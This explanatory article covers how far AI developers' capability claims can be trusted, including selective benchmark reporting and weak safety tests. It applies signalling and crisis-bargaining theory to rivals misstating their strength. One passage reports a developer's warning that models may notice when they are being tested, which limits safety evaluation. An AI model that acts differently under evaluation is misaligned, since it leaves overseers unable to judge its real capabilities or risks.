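# Credibility of AI developers' capability claims and strategic misreporting near competitive parity

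## Capability claims and the ways they can mislead

A capability claim is a developer's public statement about what its AI system can or cannot do. These claims appear in launch announcements, tables of test scores, the safety documents that accompany new models, and filings to investors. Few people outside the company can check them quickly, but many act on them. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, argues that decisions about regulation, funding and deployment already rest on questionable readings of test results. Misreporting means making one's own capability look greater or smaller than it is, through false statements, selective reporting or concealment. Most of the theory comes from economists and political scientists, who studied misreporting by firms and states long before AI developers existed.

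### One claim and four audiences

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" (software flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but would give access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own software. It committed up to $100 million in free usage.

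A rival wants to know how far behind it is. If it believes Anthropic's claim, it may hurry its own model or leave the security market to Anthropic. It may also try to persuade others not to believe the claim. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman, OpenAI's CEO, spoke of "fear-based marketing" while granting that some of the safety concerns were real. Like Anthropic, Altman had a stake in whether people believed the claim.

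The partners had been running the model for several weeks and could judge it on their own code, but customers without access, such as a hospital or a small bank, had to rely on the developer's claims when deciding whether to spend more on their defences.

Investors treat capability claims as evidence about future revenue. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, gave Anthropic a score of 9.0 for the durability of its "moat", or protection against competitors. Its assessment cited Anthropic's 10.6-point lead over OpenAI on a coding test, though its analysts thought Anthropic's hold on corporate programmers mattered more.

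Regulators read the Mythos claim as a warning. On the day of the announcement, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). In The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), Alex Stamos of the AI safety startup Corridor acknowledged a real threat from AI hackers but also made fun of Anthropic's "marketing schtick".

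A developer has reasons to give these audiences different impressions, because they will respond differently. Investors pay more for a firm that looks strong, while a regulator who thinks a system is dangerous may delay or restrict it, which gives the same firm a reason to look weak. Anthropic had to address both audiences in one document when it filed to sell shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company, with an expected value above $1 trillion, told its future shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive, and Altman complained that alarm could help a firm argue that it alone should control the technology.

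### What the developer knows and its readers do not

Most capability claims rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with one by a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out.

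A model takes such a test through a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions that give it the task, let it act and record what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for the whole infrastructure that runs a test from end to end. A better harness can raise a score with no change in the model. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a sharp rise on the index, but the newer models tested were also given stronger scaffolding (another word for the software around the model), so the rise reflects both changes. Getting a model's best performance out of it is called elicitation, and it takes time and money that a tester may not spend.

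A developer that publishes a self-reported score has chosen the model, the harness and when to stop testing, and has seen every run, while its readers see only a table of results. They may not know that the developer's best model exists. The public first learned of Mythos through an accidental data leak, as Nolan (2026) reported in March in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. In August Anthropic disclosed another internal model, "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. The company told Axios, for *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) highlighted the disclosed results of a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, on which Model 2 scored 62.8%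 and Mythos 5, the strongest model the company had announced, scored 50.3%. Anthropic's products that summer therefore lagged behind the models it had built internally.

Some of the evidence comes from staff surveys rather than test scores. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its models could automate AI research. The models had by then reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the assessment's conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Anthropic also gave METR a supplementary document that the public has not seen.

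A developer's guess about its model's capabilities is better informed than its readers' guesses, but it is sometimes wrong. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a prospectus in which the company also said that models may notice when they are being tested, which limits what it can learn about their safety.

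### Four kinds of misreporting

The crudest kind of misleading claim is a **false number**, as when a developer measures 60% and reports 70%. Chan, a researcher who works on model testing, considers outright fraud rare in the 2024 essay *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* The nearest thing to an admission concerns Meta's Llama 4 models. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as admitting that the scores "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had not run the same model on every test. Each score may have come from a real test, but a table that credits them all to one model is still false.

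Developers much more often report a **true number chosen from many**. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it advertised a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic subjects. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step and compared the result with scores that other models had earned without such prompting. Chan points out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same method as the others. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so the choice of method increased GPT-4o's lead from 0.4 points to 1.9. The caption mentioned the prompting but not that the other models were tested without it. Developers can also choose among models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of a public ranking of chatbots, found that some companies could enter several private variants at once and did not have to publish the ones that did badly.

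**Silence about a result** leaves readers with nothing to examine. After the troubled launch of Bing Chat in 2023, Microsoft patched the problems. It never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which observes that a report would have helped researchers but not Microsoft's public relations.

The last kind, a **weak test that hides ability**, serves a developer that wants its system to look harmless. Chan's example is OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 could help people make biological weapons. The study split the work into five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent, and compared participants with and without the model. Experts with GPT-4 did better at all five stages. OpenAI then treated the stages as five separate hypotheses and applied the usual statistical correction, so each result needed less than a 1% probability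 of arising by luck, instead of the normal 5%. No stage met that threshold, and OpenAI reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the whole task was what mattered, and that the experts' improvements were significant when added together. This is a strong objection to the analysis, but it does not prove motive, since the correction is ordinary practice when the hypotheses are separate. A developer can also get a reassuring result by giving the model poor tools or too little time.

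### Error and disagreement

Developers also make mistakes. Anthropic (2025) replaced "incorrect evaluation numbers" for one test in the system card of Claude Opus 4, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. One correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 changed a score from 70.7% to 70.6%, a difference too small to suggest deception. Other cases are harder to classify. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with OpenAI's year-old figures for GPT-4, although a better version of GPT-4 was already on sale. The choice favored Anthropic, but Chan thinks it was not unreasonable.

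One such case proves little, but honest errors should fall in both directions, so a long run of errors that all favour the developer would be suspicious. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) made a similar comparison by estimating the same models' ability twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers publish scores and once from benchmarks on which they do not. If developers tune their models to the published tests or report selectively, the first estimate should be higher. The difference was not statistically significant. This counts against large and general inflation, but it is much weaker evidence about any single flattering table and no evidence about understatement.

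Developers can also omit information for innocent reasons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in what they disclose about chemical and biological tests. It suggested that some left out details because they had not thought to include them, and others because they feared revealing sensitive information.

Sometimes everyone accepts the numbers but disputes what they mean. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on "partial pass" and 41.7% on "strict pass", according to Anthropic's table as reproduced by the software company Vellum. The earlier Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions, and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top if those substitute answers counted, and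 much lower if refusals counted as failures. The first ranking may suit a customer who will receive the substitute answers, but someone who wants to know what Fable 5 does by itself needs the second. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Disagreement starts to become misreporting when a developer publishes a number without explanation, knowing that readers will take it to mean something it does not support.

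### Talk, signals and evidence

A small example with two firms introduces the theory. Firm A is either strong or weak, and only A knows which, so its strength is private information. Firm B knows only that 30% of firms like A are strong, and it must decide whether to enter A's market. If B enters, it earns 4 against a weak A and loses 6 against a strong one. If it stays out, it earns nothing. Let *p* be B's belief, the probability it assigns to A being strong. Entry then earns B an average of 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, so B enters whenever *p* is below 0.4. Here *p* is 0.3, so B enters. A would gain 8 if B stayed out, whether A is strong or weak.

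Suppose A announces that it is strong. This is cheap talk, a statement that costs nothing to make and cannot be checked. A strong firm will certainly make it. If a weak firm makes it with probability *q*, B should revise its belief that A is strong to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*). As long as *q* is below about 0.64, this belief exceeds 0.4 and B stays out. But then every weak firm gains 8 by making the announcement, so *q* rises to 1, the belief falls back to 0.3, and B enters, as it would have without the announcement.

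That resting point is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies and beliefs in which no actor gains by changing its own strategy alone. In games of this type, the beliefs must also follow from the strategies by the rules of probability, a condition that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formalizes. Economists call this uninformative outcome babbling. The general reason for it, given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is that talk carries no information when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is.

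Talk works well when the two sides' interests agree. Farrell and Rabin imagine a worker, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who must give her either a demanding or an undemanding job. Both do best when the job fits, so she has no reason to lie. *The Confidence Game* (2026) summarises a 1982 result by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that, between full agreement and full conflict, talk carries less information as interests diverge. It also mentions later work in which speakers are penalised for lying or have a reputation to build. Both conditions matter for a company that publishes new scores every few months.

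A strong firm has two better ways to be believed. The first is a costly signal, an action that shows strength because a weaker actor would not find it worthwhile. Suppose firm A offers to do a large amount of customers' work for free. This costs A 3 if its model is strong but 12 if its model is weak, because a weak model needs many more attempts and much more human repair. Keeping B out is worth 8 to A in either case, so A makes the offer only if its model is strong, and B can safely take it as proof. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies such models to competition between states over powerful AI. In that setting, the private information is what a state would do with a decisive advantage, and the signals include costs the state incurs immediately and commitments it would be penalized for breaking.

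The second is verifiable disclosure, which means revealing evidence that can be withheld but not faked. If A can let B run a test that only a strong system passes, a strong A will do so, and B will take a refusal as a sign of weakness. When firms vary in strength, the strongest disclose first, the next strongest disclose to avoid being mistaken for weaker firms, and so on, until silence itself suggests weakness. Economists call this unravelling. According to *Verification Required* (2026), it requires evidence that is easy to provide and verify. Readers must also know that the evidence exists, but they often do not when a developer has unreleased models and unpublished runs.

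Anthropic's announcement of Mythos combined cheap talk, verifiable claims and possible costly signals. The claim that the model had found "thousands" of flaws was close to cheap talk at the time, since outsiders could not count them. But outsiders could verify the particular flaws the company described that programmers had since repaired, including a 27-year-old one in an operating system with a reputation for security. For many unrepaired flaws, the company published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text, which lets anyone confirm later that the text has not changed. The possible costly signals are less convincing. Offering free usage can also win customers, and it costs the company its computing rather than the list price. Withholding the model from general sale gives up revenue, but a firm with a weak model would give up less. According to Anthropic's first update on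 the work, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the count had passed ten thousand by May, and checking and repairing the flaws had become the bottleneck.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models one speaker addressing two listeners, which fits a developer that wants to look strong to investors and weak to a regulator. Neither listener could believe what the developer said in private, because it would want to say the same thing whatever the truth. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so the incentives to exaggerate and to understate can cancel out. Suppose a strong developer that admits its strength gains 5 from investors and loses 2 to regulation, while a weak developer that admits its weakness loses 2 from investors and avoids a loss of 3 from unnecessary regulation. Honesty leaves the strong developer better off by 3 and the weak one by 1, so both tell the truth.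 Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, later reported a laboratory experiment in which adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first.

The balance is easily upset. If admitting weakness would lose the weak developer 6 with investors instead of 2, it comes out 3 ahead by claiming strength and accepting the regulation, and nobody learns anything from the public claim. Some analysts told Wang and Soni that valuations in the industry can change with each release, so the larger loss may be more realistic.

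## Why rivals may misstate their strength

Investors and regulators also respond to capability claims, but a rival competes with the firm that makes them and will use whatever it learns. Political scientists have studied this problem most closely in war, where leaders misjudge each other's strength. Most start from Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why two sensible governments would ever fight when both know that fighting is wasteful.

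### The bargain that both sides should prefer

Suppose two sides must divide 100 dollars. They can agree on a split, or either side can start a fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives the whole 100 to the winner. If both have an even chance of winning, each can expect 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars from a fight. Neither should accept less than that, but any split from 30–70 to 70–30 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would. This range exists only because fighting would cost the two sides a combined 40 dollars.

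Now suppose each side is certain it would win. Each values the fight at 80 dollars and will accept no less, so no split of the 100 dollars can satisfy both.

Between these extremes, let side A believe that its chance of winning is *p*, and let side B believe that its own chance is *r*. A will not settle for less than 100*p* − 20, nor B for less than 100*r* − 20. A deal exists only if the two minimum demands fit into the 100 dollars:

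(100*p* − 20) + (100*r* − 20) ≤ 100, which simplifies to *p* + *r* ≤ 1.4.

Only one side can win, so the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1. If fighting over a $100 prize costs each side $20, the combined cost is 0.4 of the prize, and the two sides can still agree as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1.4. If fighting cost each side only $5, that limit would fall to 1.1. Two rivals who each felt 60% sure of winning would then fail to agree, although they would have settled when fighting cost $20 each.

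Fearon considers three reasons both sides could be so confident. Emotion may lead leaders to believe their own propaganda. The problem may be so complex that two analysts with the same facts reach different forecasts. Or each side may have private information about its own forces. Only the last explanation is compatible with full rationality, because fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate.

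But private information alone does not explain a war. Each side knows that the other has secrets, so each ought to distrust its own estimate of its chance of winning. If they pooled what they knew, their estimates would add up to 1 and they would see a deal that both preferred to fighting. Fearon therefore asks why they do not tell each other.

### Why an announcement changes nothing

Fearon's answer uses a game in which A proposes a division and B either accepts it or fights. In an invented example, B is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 30% chance, and only B knows which. Fighting still costs each side $20, so a strong B will accept any offer of at least $50, and a weak B will accept any offer of at least $10.

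If A offers 50, B always accepts and A keeps 50. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with an average of 30 − 20 = 10. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong, the low offer earns A an average of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66, which is more than the certain 50. So A makes the low offer and runs a 30% risk of war. Fearon shows more generally that, under broad conditions, A's best demand carries some risk of war as long as A's costs of fighting are not too large.

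Suppose B can speak first. Its words are cheap talk, and they don't change the outcome, just as they didn't for the firm that wanted to keep a rival out of its market. If A raised its offer to 50 whenever B claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim and collect 50 instead of 10. Every type of B (every version of B that A considers possible) will say whatever brings the largest offer, so A still offers 10 and still faces a 30% risk of war. Fearon proves this more generally for the case where B's cost of fighting is secret. In any equilibrium in which A does not choose its offer at random, A's offer and the risk of war are the same as if B had said nothing.

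A loses by not knowing B's type. Against a strong B, it ends up with 10 dollars when a better offer would have left it with 50. If A knew B's type for certain, it would offer 50 dollars to a strong B and 10 to a weak one, and would earn 78 dollars on average instead of 66. A should therefore be willing to pay up to 12 dollars for a reliable report of B's type. B would report its own type for free, but A couldn't rely on what it said.

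In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German leadership largely discounted the warning, since Russia would have said much the same if it had been bluffing.

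### When talk does inform

Fearon's result depends on a single encounter, in which words matter only through the demand that follows them. Fearon concedes in a note that the conclusion changes if the parties meet often enough, in similar enough situations, for a reputation to be worth having. Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002) builds a theory of diplomacy on this exception. If a state is caught bluffing, others will be less likely to believe its next warning, so it has a reason to save its bluffs for disputes that matter a great deal.

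AI developers make new claims with every release, which gives them repeated chances to build a reputation for honesty. It is harder to ensure that this reputation keeps them honest. It grows only if the audience eventually finds out what was true, and it restrains a firm only if the firm expects to need it later. A developer that is about to sell shares, or that believes the next model will decide the race, has less reason to care whether anyone trusts it in two years.

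Words can also inform because of how other people react to them. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, distinguishes costly from costless signals as game theorists do. A message is a costly signal if sending it costs 100 dollars, but costless if sending it is free, even if it leads someone else to take 100 dollars from the sender. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager argues that costless threats can be believable because a threat changes how the threatened government sees and treats the one that made it, and only a sufficiently determined government will accept those consequences. A developer that announces a dangerous capability risks a similar reaction from regulators, which makes its claim somewhat more credible than a boast about an essay-writing score.

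Talk can also convey information about things other than strength. Fearon cites a bargaining model by Farrell and Gibbons in which cheap talk credibly shows that a party is serious about negotiating at all.

Diplomats behave as if they learn from conversation. Trager reports that about half the inferences that British foreign policy elites recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters, though this doesn't show how often those inferences were correct.

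### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

In the numerical example, B always wants to look strong. Exaggeration can win concessions in the present dispute and deter challenges in later ones. But Fearon also gives reasons why a government might want to look weaker or less determined than it is. A government that reveals its forces may show an enemy where to attack, or lose the benefit of striking first. One that reveals its intentions may look like the aggressor and turn others against it. For this reason, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, disguised how firmly Berlin supported Austria in 1914. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have grasped until late in the crisis that Germany needed a stronger warning.

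The 1904 war between Russia and Japan is an example of a rival concealing its strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. These probabilities add up to nearly 1.5, too high for any deal in the 100-dollar example. Japan had the better information, since its intelligence service had studied the Russian forces in the region closely and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Most historians of the war say Japan was also willing to compromise.

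Before the Russo-Japanese War, Japan did not explain to Russia that the war would be closer than it looked. Russia would have had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and a convincing explanation would have revealed how Japan planned to win, making a Japanese victory less likely. An AI developer faces a version of this problem when the most persuasive evidence of its lead is the method that produced it.

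Fearon acknowledges a weakness in this part of the theory. If secret strength often mattered, leaders who met unexpected firmness should sometimes have concluded that the other side was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders constantly revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight. Disagreements about power may therefore come more from differences in judgement than from secrets. This doubt is important for capability claims because applying the theory to them would rely on its account of hidden strength rather than hidden determination.

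### Why costly signals help only in part

A government whose statements are not believed can turn to costly signals. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would embarrass a leader who broke them. The most convincing signals tend to be those that create a real risk of war, because that risk is what a weaker or less determined government most wants to avoid. Mobilising an army may persuade an opponent to back down, but it may also start the war that better information was supposed to prevent.

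In extreme cases, a rising state may start a war to prove that it is stronger than others realise, and a state that others think is declining may fight to prove them wrong.

The evidence on public commitments is mixed. Trager's review describes experiments in which voters punish leaders who make threats and then back down, but also a wide range of work that questions how much leaders' fear of this punishment affects a crisis.

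Fey found that rational learning from new signals can raise the risk of war, because it changes what the sides demand as well as how uncertain they are. Using the earlier numbers, suppose A starts with a 60% belief that B is strong. The low offer would earn A an average of only 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10 = 42, so A offers 50 and there is no war. Then an imperfect test lowers A's belief to 30%. A switches to the low offer, and there is a 30% chance that the test has misled A and B will fight. A noisy benchmark that makes a rival look beatable could have a similar effect.

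### Secrets about cost and secrets about strength

The problem may be the procedure, and the sides might do better with a mediator, more rounds of offers, or an arbitrator who hears them separately. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) uses a theorem called the revelation principle to examine all such procedures at once.

Any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure can be reproduced by a clerk. Each side privately tells the clerk its type, and the clerk imposes the result those two types would have reached under the original procedure. Both sides can report honestly, because if a weak side could gain by telling the clerk it was strong, it could also have gained under the original procedure by behaving as a strong side does, and the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. So to show that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is enough to show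 that no clerk who makes honesty worthwhile can guarantee it.

If a clerk never allows a war, a side's report affects only the share it receives. Every type of that side would then make whichever report brought the largest average share, so the clerk must give every type the same share on average. The strong or determined can therefore expect a better deal than the weak only where there is some danger of war.

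This requirement is easy to meet when the only secret is how much a fight would cost each side. Suppose both sides know the odds of winning are even, but neither knows the other's cost. If the clerk splits the 100 dollars equally, both accept, because each values a fight at 50 dollars minus its own cost. This procedure never ends in war, although many others sometimes would.

Secrets about strength are harder to deal with than secrets about costs, because a side's strength, unlike its costs, affects what its rival would get from a fight. Suppose two sides are competing for 100 dollars, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. Equals have even odds against each other, and a strong side beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong side that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects to win with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7. If fighting costs each side 20 dollars, a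 strong side expects to gain 50 from it, so an equal split still satisfies everybody. If fighting costs only 10, a strong side will demand 60. A weak side must get 60 as well, or it would claim to be strong. Satisfying both would take 120 dollars, and there are only 100, so no procedure can guarantee peace.

Fey and Ramsay prove the general rule. Every procedure that lets the sides refuse a deal carries some risk of war unless the combined costs of fighting, as a share of the prize, reach a threshold. To find the threshold, they add the chances of winning for the strongest type on each side, each measured against the average opponent it might face, and subtract 1. In the example, the threshold is 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4. This is the same 1.4 condition as before, now applied to the strongest type on each side because all the others can imitate it.

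High costs of war make peace possible but don't guarantee it. In a 2003 model by Reed, one side makes a single offer without knowing the odds of winning. If it considers every value in a range equally likely, it will make an offer that is sure to avoid war only when the costs are at least twice Fey and Ramsay's minimum. An outsider can sometimes make up the shortfall with money. In the example with costs of 10, a subsidy of 20 dollars would let the clerk pay each side the 60 dollars it requires.

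The distinction matters for capability claims because what a developer conceals about its models is a secret about strength. A secret about how long its investors will tolerate losses is closer to one about cost and, by this reasoning, does less harm.

### Secrets that the rivals make themselves

The explanations so far assume that rivals have private information from the start. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with none. The states invest in military capacity and then bargain, and they have reasons to keep each other guessing about their exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

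Each side chooses its arms level in a way that its rival cannot predict, roughly because a side whose choice was predictable could gain by secretly departing from it. Suppose everyone were sure that A had armed to a particular level. The two sides would settle peacefully on that basis, so A could have saved money by secretly arming less and still received the same settlement. If everyone were sure instead that A had no arms, A could gain by secretly acquiring some and fighting.

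Secrecy makes it possible for rivals to misstate their strength. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013), when rivals can observe military investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive attack deters large build-ups and peace prevails. When states can hide their investment, they are tempted to finish a build-up before their rivals can stop it. Their rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence that any build-up exists.

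Talks between rivals can encourage them to arm. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2013) models two states that secretly decide whether to pay for arms and then make demands on each other. If the demands add up to more than the prize, they fight. For any given level of arms, cheap talk before the demands can reduce the risk of war, partly because it helps the states coordinate on compatible demands. But by making disputes between strong states less dangerous, it can also make becoming strong more attractive. In some cases more states arm, and the overall risk of war ends up higher than it would have been without talks. A mediator with no information or money of its own could broker peace without this side effect.

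AI developers may be in a similar position. They also decide privately how much to invest in models that outsiders cannot see, and a forum for exchanging reassurances might change what they build as well as what they say. But developers would have commercial reasons for secrecy even if they had no rival to keep guessing, so their secrecy alone does not show that this mechanism applies to them.

### When strength is easy to show

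In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already refused several demands to surrender. He had no reason to trust the latest claim of overwhelming force, so he asked to see the force himself. A Confederate general, Simon Buckner, let him ride along the lines and count the artillery. Wilder then surrendered, which avoided a battle.

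In *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, Lindsey (2015) challenges the usual account with an episode from 1887, when Bismarck revealed his strength by showing the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. Soldiers and statesmen have often found such easy and convincing ways to reveal their strength. If these demonstrations are available, unravelling should end bluffing.

Lindsey concludes that when wars still occur, the sides must sometimes be unwilling to reveal their strength rather than unable to. They are unwilling because revealing it would give up the advantage of surprise. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American planners expected about 10,000 casualties from a direct assault on Kuwait, and Iraqi commanders were counting on heavy American losses to bring about a negotiated settlement. The Americans had a better plan, which was to attack through the desert to the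 west, and they expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties from it. They could easily have shown Iraq that this plan was feasible, since most of the satellite navigation receivers it relied on were commercial models. But Iraq would then have moved its troops, and the plan would have lost much of its value.

The same motive can lead a weak side to hide its weakness even when it has no hope of getting a better deal by bluffing. In 1756 British leaders believed exaggerated reports of a French invasion force on the Channel. They kept too much of their fleet at home, and France took Minorca. In Lindsey's model, then, overestimating an opponent can lead to war just as underestimating one can, and a willingness to fight does not prove strength.

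This motive disappears when war is costly enough, because every type in the model then prefers to reveal what it has and settle. The model also assumes that revelation is free and perfectly believable, which Lindsey admits is a simplification, and the two cases illustrate the argument more than they test it. Still, the argument is useful. If a firm could easily prove its claim but does not, one should ask what it would lose by proving it before concluding that the claim is false.

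AI developers can often demonstrate their strength. The partners who ran Claude Mythos Preview on their own code were in much the same position as Wilder on his ride. A developer can also show what a model does without revealing how it was made, so it may give away less than the Americans would have in 1991. But a rival who learns that a result is possible will still know where to direct its research, and an attacker who learns which flaws a model can find may hurry to exploit them before anyone fixes them.

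### How well the model fits AI firms

In the analogy with states that bargain to avoid war, AI developers divide customers, investors' money, skilled staff and computing capacity. The race itself, with its spending on ever larger models, price cuts and hurried releases, corresponds to war. The bargaining part of the analogy fits poorly, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not negotiate shares of the market for coding tools, and competition law would forbid them to.

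Some negotiations resemble the 100-dollar game. Suppose two developers consider a merger, and the combined company would be worth 100. If they race instead, each pays 20 and the winner takes the market. If each puts its own chance of winning at 75%, each wants at least 55% of the combined company, so the merger fails, although at least one of them must be wrong. Licensing talks and attempts to settle a lawsuit can break down in the same way. Fearon points out that economists explain costly trials by the same mechanism, with each party holding private information about the strength of its case. Governments negotiating limits on AI development would resemble the game even more closely, because they can count each other's data centres from satellites but cannot see how good the models inside are, and no court has authority over them.

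Firms can usually turn to a court, which weakens the most pessimistic result. Fey and Ramsay assume that either side can reject a settlement at any stage and fight, because states cannot bind themselves. They note that economists studying trade normally assume people cannot back out of a contract once they have agreed to it. Two companies in merger talks can sign such contracts and let an accountant or engineer inspect the evidence in confidence. They still have an incentive to mislead each other, but they have remedies that Russia and Japan lacked in 1904.

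More of the theory stops applying when rivals are not negotiating a bargain. Fey and Ramsay's negotiations end in either a settlement or a war, whereas competing developers can go on for years with neither. There is no agreement for overconfidence to prevent, so the 1.4 limit does not apply. The prize is not fixed either, because the market for AI can grow while firms compete for it. Some of the costs of competing also bring benefits, unlike spending on war, which the theory treats as destroyed. Money spent on an AI race buys better models, and customers gain from a price cut that hurts both sellers. An arrangement that spares the rivals the cost of fighting counts as peace in the theory, but those customers might see it as a cartel.

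The cheap talk argument applies better to AI developers because it doesn't depend on a bargain. It assumes only that a speaker wants the same reaction from its listener whether the speaker is strong or weak. If every developer wants its rivals to give up on coding tools, the rivals learn nothing from its claim to lead in coding, and they will discount it as Jagow discounted the Russian warnings.

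But not every developer may want its rivals to give up. A discouraged rival may cut its spending, while an alarmed one may double it, and a developer that is ahead without its rivals knowing may prefer them to think they have plenty of time. B always wants a smaller demand in Fearon's game, but in a race, the impression a firm should want to give depends on how its rivals would change their effort, which can differ between a firm that is ahead and one that is behind.

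## Whether near parity makes misreporting more likely

Rivals near parity, meaning that their true capabilities are close together, may be the most likely to mislead each other. A small distortion might make a firm in a close race appear to take the lead, whereas a clear leader has little need to exaggerate and a firm far behind is unlikely to be believed if it does. Political scientists have tested a related idea on two centuries of disputes between states, but they counted fights rather than false claims.

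This suspicion conflates three claims: that a contest between equals is the hardest to predict, that equals have more private information about their strength than unequal rivals do, and that a small change in what others believe is most useful when the contest is close.

Misreporting requires a secret and a reason to distort it, and a contest can be unpredictable without either side having a secret. Two chess players with the same rating may have published every game they ever played, and still no one can say which of them will win. A heavy favourite, on the other hand, may be hiding an injury. If *P* is one side's chance of winning, *P*(1 − *P*) measures how unpredictable the result is. It is 0.25 when the odds are even and 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance, whatever the players know about each other. The hypothesis that near parity makes misreporting more likely therefore depends on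 the claims about private information and the value of beliefs.

### Whether equals have more to hide

Secrets might matter more between equals for an arithmetical reason. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state whose unknown strength can raise or lower its chance of winning by equal amounts around an average. If the average is 50%, the true chance could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If the average is 90%, it can only be between 80% and 100%. Even odds therefore allow the most uncertainty about the true chance, but evenly matched rivals need not have large secrets, as the chess players show.

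In *Information, Power, and War*, Reed (2003) argued that states do fill it. Reed's model resembles Fearon's single-demand game. The challenger makes the demand, and both sides know what fighting would cost, but only the defender knows the true odds of victory.

Fey (2015) solves a version of this game in *Learning to Fight*. For example, the prize might be $100 and a fight might cost each side $20. If the challenger thinks its chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, its best demand leads to war 60% of the time. The risk falls to 20% if the challenger can narrow the range to between 25% and 75%, and to zero if it can narrow it to between 30% and 70%.

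The risk of war depends on the width of the range, not its midpoint. A challenger that puts its chance of winning between 50% and 100% also runs a 20% risk of war, even though it is clearly the favourite. So in this game, parity makes war more likely only if rivals know less about each other's strength when they are closely matched.

Reed tested this on the standard datasets of militarised disputes and national capabilities, which go back to 1816. The capability data combine public quantities such as soldiers, military spending, steel production and population. Reed concluded that information gaps are greatest when states are near parity and make conflict more likely there.

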